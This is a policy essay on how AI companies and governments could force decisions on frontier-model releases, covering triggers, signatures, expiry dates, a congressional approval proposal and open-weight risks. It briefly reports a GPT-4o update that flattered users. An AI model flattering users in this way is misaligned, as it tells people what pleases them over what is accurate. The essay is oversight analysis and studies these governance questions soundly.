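*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. They described a debate at both companies about whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem of controlling the models, while others want training to stop. Several fear that executives will put profit before safety.

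Anthropic has made an explicit decision on the broadest question, though employees may dislike it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. It is less clear who decides whether to keep a particular model internal. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills about new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good reason not to treat internal use as the cautious option. Keeping a model internal would also avoid triggering the requirement to publish a report under the Californian and New York laws.

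### Matching the procedure to the obstacle

Automatic triggers help when the obstacle is someone's ruling on whether a procedure covers a model. The best triggers are events that anyone can check, such as a model first getting permission to change the company's code or its fiftieth internal user logging in. With such a trigger, citing the lawyers would not have exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review, and Mythos Preview would have belonged in Anthropic's Risk Report without anyone having to "determine" that it did. OpenAI's trigger for updates, a significant increase in capability, is weaker because it depends on someone's judgement.

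The event also has to come early enough. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says it now sees risks "emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is still working on the framework, so this is not yet a rule that could stop a run.

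A standing list of questions ensures that issues are considered without anyone having to speak up, as a required sycophancy test would have done for the GPT-4o update. A list also draws attention away from issues it leaves out, so one question should be open-ended, such as "Has any tester noticed something that the test results don't explain?" Removing a question, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its framework's tracked categories, needs as much care as adding one.

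Requiring a named person's signature before proceeding deals with questions that would otherwise come up too late, because the launch has to wait for the answer. This requirement would also have helped in Anthropic's outsourced cyber tests. But the signer needs something specific to sign. Anthropic's research leaders approved the internal use of Mythos Preview after the 24-hour review, and there is no sign that they had to address long sessions. Asking them to sign the statement "I have seen the results for sessions longer than a day and accept the remaining risk" would have exposed the gap, because a one-day review couldn't have produced those results. The signer also shouldn't be able to waive the requirement alone, as the manager of the booster project could before the Challenger disaster.

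In the setter model, the testing committee got 2 weeks without a vote because only one person could make proposals. Giving staff the right to place items on the agenda breaks that monopoly. For example, a company could let any two employees who have worked with a model put a question to the next release meeting, forbid the chair from removing it, and require a written answer before launch. Requiring two people would discourage frivolous items, but it would also exclude an employee with a well-founded worry that nobody else shared. California's anonymous reporting channel is similar, but narrower and slower.

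Employees will not use such a right if they expect to lose their jobs for it. Outsiders may be more willing to speak up. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". They may notice problems that employees keep quiet about, but managers can acknowledge their concerns without acting on them unless the company's rules require a response.

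Decision-makers can avoid take-it-or-leave-it proposals by requiring written alternatives, including no release. In April 2025, one alternative to launching the flattering version of GPT-4o was to keep the March version for another two weeks while the Model Behavior team tried the other candidates. This would have been easy, since the March version was already running. No release was also less drastic than it sounds in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. A proposer who has to describe an option she dislikes can easily make it look foolish, so someone else should write that part of the memo.

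Expiry dates make people review old approvals. If AISI's approval of internet access in cyber tests had lapsed with each more capable model, someone would have had to renew it for Claude Mythos 5. Expiry dates would also suit limited releases that were supposed to be temporary, and old models that have dropped out of regular risk reports. An expiry date works only if use stops when the approval lapses, because nobody needs to act if use can continue "pending renewal". An abrupt stop might harm a hospital that relies on the model, so some approvals would need a short grace period with a fixed end.

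Publishing reasons does less to force a decision beforehand. The Commerce Department could have published its reasons for restricting Fable 5 without considering whether GPT-5.5 had the same flaw. But an official drafting the explanation might have noticed the problem, and outsiders could have asked about GPT-5.5 once the explanation was published.

### A ban until Congress votes

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), combines several of these designs in a proposal for the government's own use of AI. Congress would name certain high-risk areas "Protected Use Cases" and ban AI in them by default. These areas could include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. The president could get an exception for a particular system only if Congress passed a law allowing it.

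LawAI gives the example of a system that combines government records, purchased data and camera footage, identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It might catch many criminals, but a president could also use it to investigate opponents and ignore allies. Civil servants can refuse to take part in such an abuse, and have reason to because they may be prosecuted for it, but the threat of prosecution would not deter an AI system built to obey.

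To get approval, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards, and the people who could operate it. Congress could amend the plan, so the president could not make a take-it-or-leave-it offer as Oregon's school officials did. Congress could also set an expiry date, specify which later changes would need new approval, and make the approval void if the government broke any of its conditions. Officials who wilfully ignored the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

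LawAI would exempt testing and development, along with systems unlikely to threaten liberty, such as narrow AI tools. An agency might then label an operational system a test, much as Google labeled a public release experimental. LawAI accepts that Congress would have to define the exemption carefully.

The main objection is that Congress is gridlocked and lacks technical expertise. LawAI proposes a new research office with separate staff for each party, which would help with the expertise but not with the gridlock. As with the MONITOR Act, inaction alone could keep a useful system out of service. That risk may be acceptable for a system that helps decide whom to prosecute, but it would be far too great for a company's routine product updates. The proposal is therefore a better model for a few dangerous uses than for releases in general.

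### An illustrative calculation

A concern usually has to pass several steps before it reaches a decision, and modest losses at each step add up. Suppose that someone raises a particular concern with probability 0.7. If someone raises it, the company rules it in scope with probability 0.8, and if it is in scope, the right people hear it before launch with probability 0.75. The chance that it reaches a decision is

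0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42

These numbers are invented, but they show how changes to different steps compare.

| Procedure | Raised | In scope | Heard in time | Reaches a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special procedure | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 42% |
| Automatic trigger only | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 52.5% |
| Standing list only | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 57% |
| List and trigger | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 71% |
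| List, trigger and required signature | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |

With the list and trigger in place, most of the remaining failures occur because decisions come too late. A company would gain at most another 4 percentage points by improving its list further, but 24 by making the launch wait for a signature.

A launch may also involve more than one serious concern. If it involves five independent concerns, the chance that all five reach a decision is about 1% with no special procedure, 18% with the list and trigger, and 77% with the signature as well. The calculation does not measure the quality of the decisions.

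### Objections to forcing a decision

Executives have limited attention, and each question they must answer leaves less time for the others. In the example, suppose the list and trigger send so many concerns to the release meeting that the chance of executives hearing any given concern in time falls from 0.75 to 0.44. The chance of a decision is then about 42%, the same as before the reform. If a signature were required, the overload would cause delay or careless signing instead.

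There is a good case for keeping the list of release questions short and letting junior staff settle minor ones. Reviewers can also reuse an earlier answer if the facts behind it haven't changed. But someone has to check whether they have, and it should not be the person who wants the launch.

Ritual compliance is harder to prevent. After approving sixty harmless updates, a reviewer may sign the next without reading the results, and the signature won't show the difference. Asking reviewers for specific findings helps a little, because an answer to "How did the model behave in its longest session?" takes more work to fake than an answer to "Have you considered long sessions?" A company could also test the process by occasionally submitting a version with a known fault, such as flattering users, to see whether reviewers stop it.

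Executives also worry that a rival will overtake them while they deliberate. Jackson said some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and thought Anthropic or companies further behind might exploit the delay. In February 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn its original promise to pause training, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

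Events later that year suggest that companies can resist the pressure, though it is real. OpenAI paused some of its model work in August, only days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By November, Anthropic was also delaying a training run. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is some evidence against the idea that investors will always punish a delay, although one morning's trading proves little, and Jackson had seen signs in September that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

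The objection also fails to distinguish the delay caused by asking a question from the delay caused by the answer. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview blocked wider use for 24 hours. Delays of weeks or months usually come from someone answering "not yet", and an executive who fears that answer has a reason to want the question asked before launch rather than after. Competition remains a strong argument for applying the same rules to every company by law. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much AI development should slow down, but both want the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases.

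The most serious problem is reviewers who share the proposer's interests. They may own stock in the company, work to the same deadlines and hope for promotion from the executive whose launch they are reviewing. A procedure can make them answer a question but can't make them impartial. Jackson thought OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but also thought that no private company should make such decisions alone.

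It would help if reviewers had the power to delay a launch and their pay and careers didn't depend on it. A company that picks and pays its own outside reviewers may end up with agreeable ones. Government reviewers have interests of their own, as the administration's quarrel with Anthropic illustrated. Amodei wants a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and Lifland replies that contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Reviewers can also be too cautious, and will tend to refuse releases if they are blamed for every accident but get no credit for a useful model. Written reasons help with bias in either direction because someone else can check them.

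Even a biased review can be better than none, because after a nondecision everyone can truthfully say that the question never reached them. If reviewers must record that they saw a warning and accepted the risk, directors, regulators or a court can later hold them accountable for that decision.

### Releases that nobody can recall

Most of these procedures rely on a company being able to reverse a release. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o within days, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the day it received the government's letter. Neither company could have done this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run them. When OpenAI postponed its open model in 2025, Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

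Approval to offer a model through the company's own servers should not count as approval to publish its weights. Once people have copies, an expiry date is useless, and the company can't monitor what they do with the model or stop them from retraining it to remove its safeguards. Reviewers need to test a version whose safeguards someone has tried to remove, and to consider what people might do with the model in five years, when the tools for modifying it will be better. An employee who raises a concern a week after an ordinary launch may still get the model withdrawn, but the company can't recall weights it has already published.

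Publishing weights lets independent researchers study a model closely and means customers don't have to depend on one company to keep it running. For a small model well behind the frontier, these benefits may easily outweigh the risk. For a more capable model, the developer could offer access through its own servers for several months, then decide separately whether to publish the weights, with evidence from real use. Waiting delays the benefits but leaves the developer free to publish or withhold the weights. In the United States, companies will have to impose this waiting period on themselves, because the secret federal framework for early access reportedly excludes models that anyone can download.
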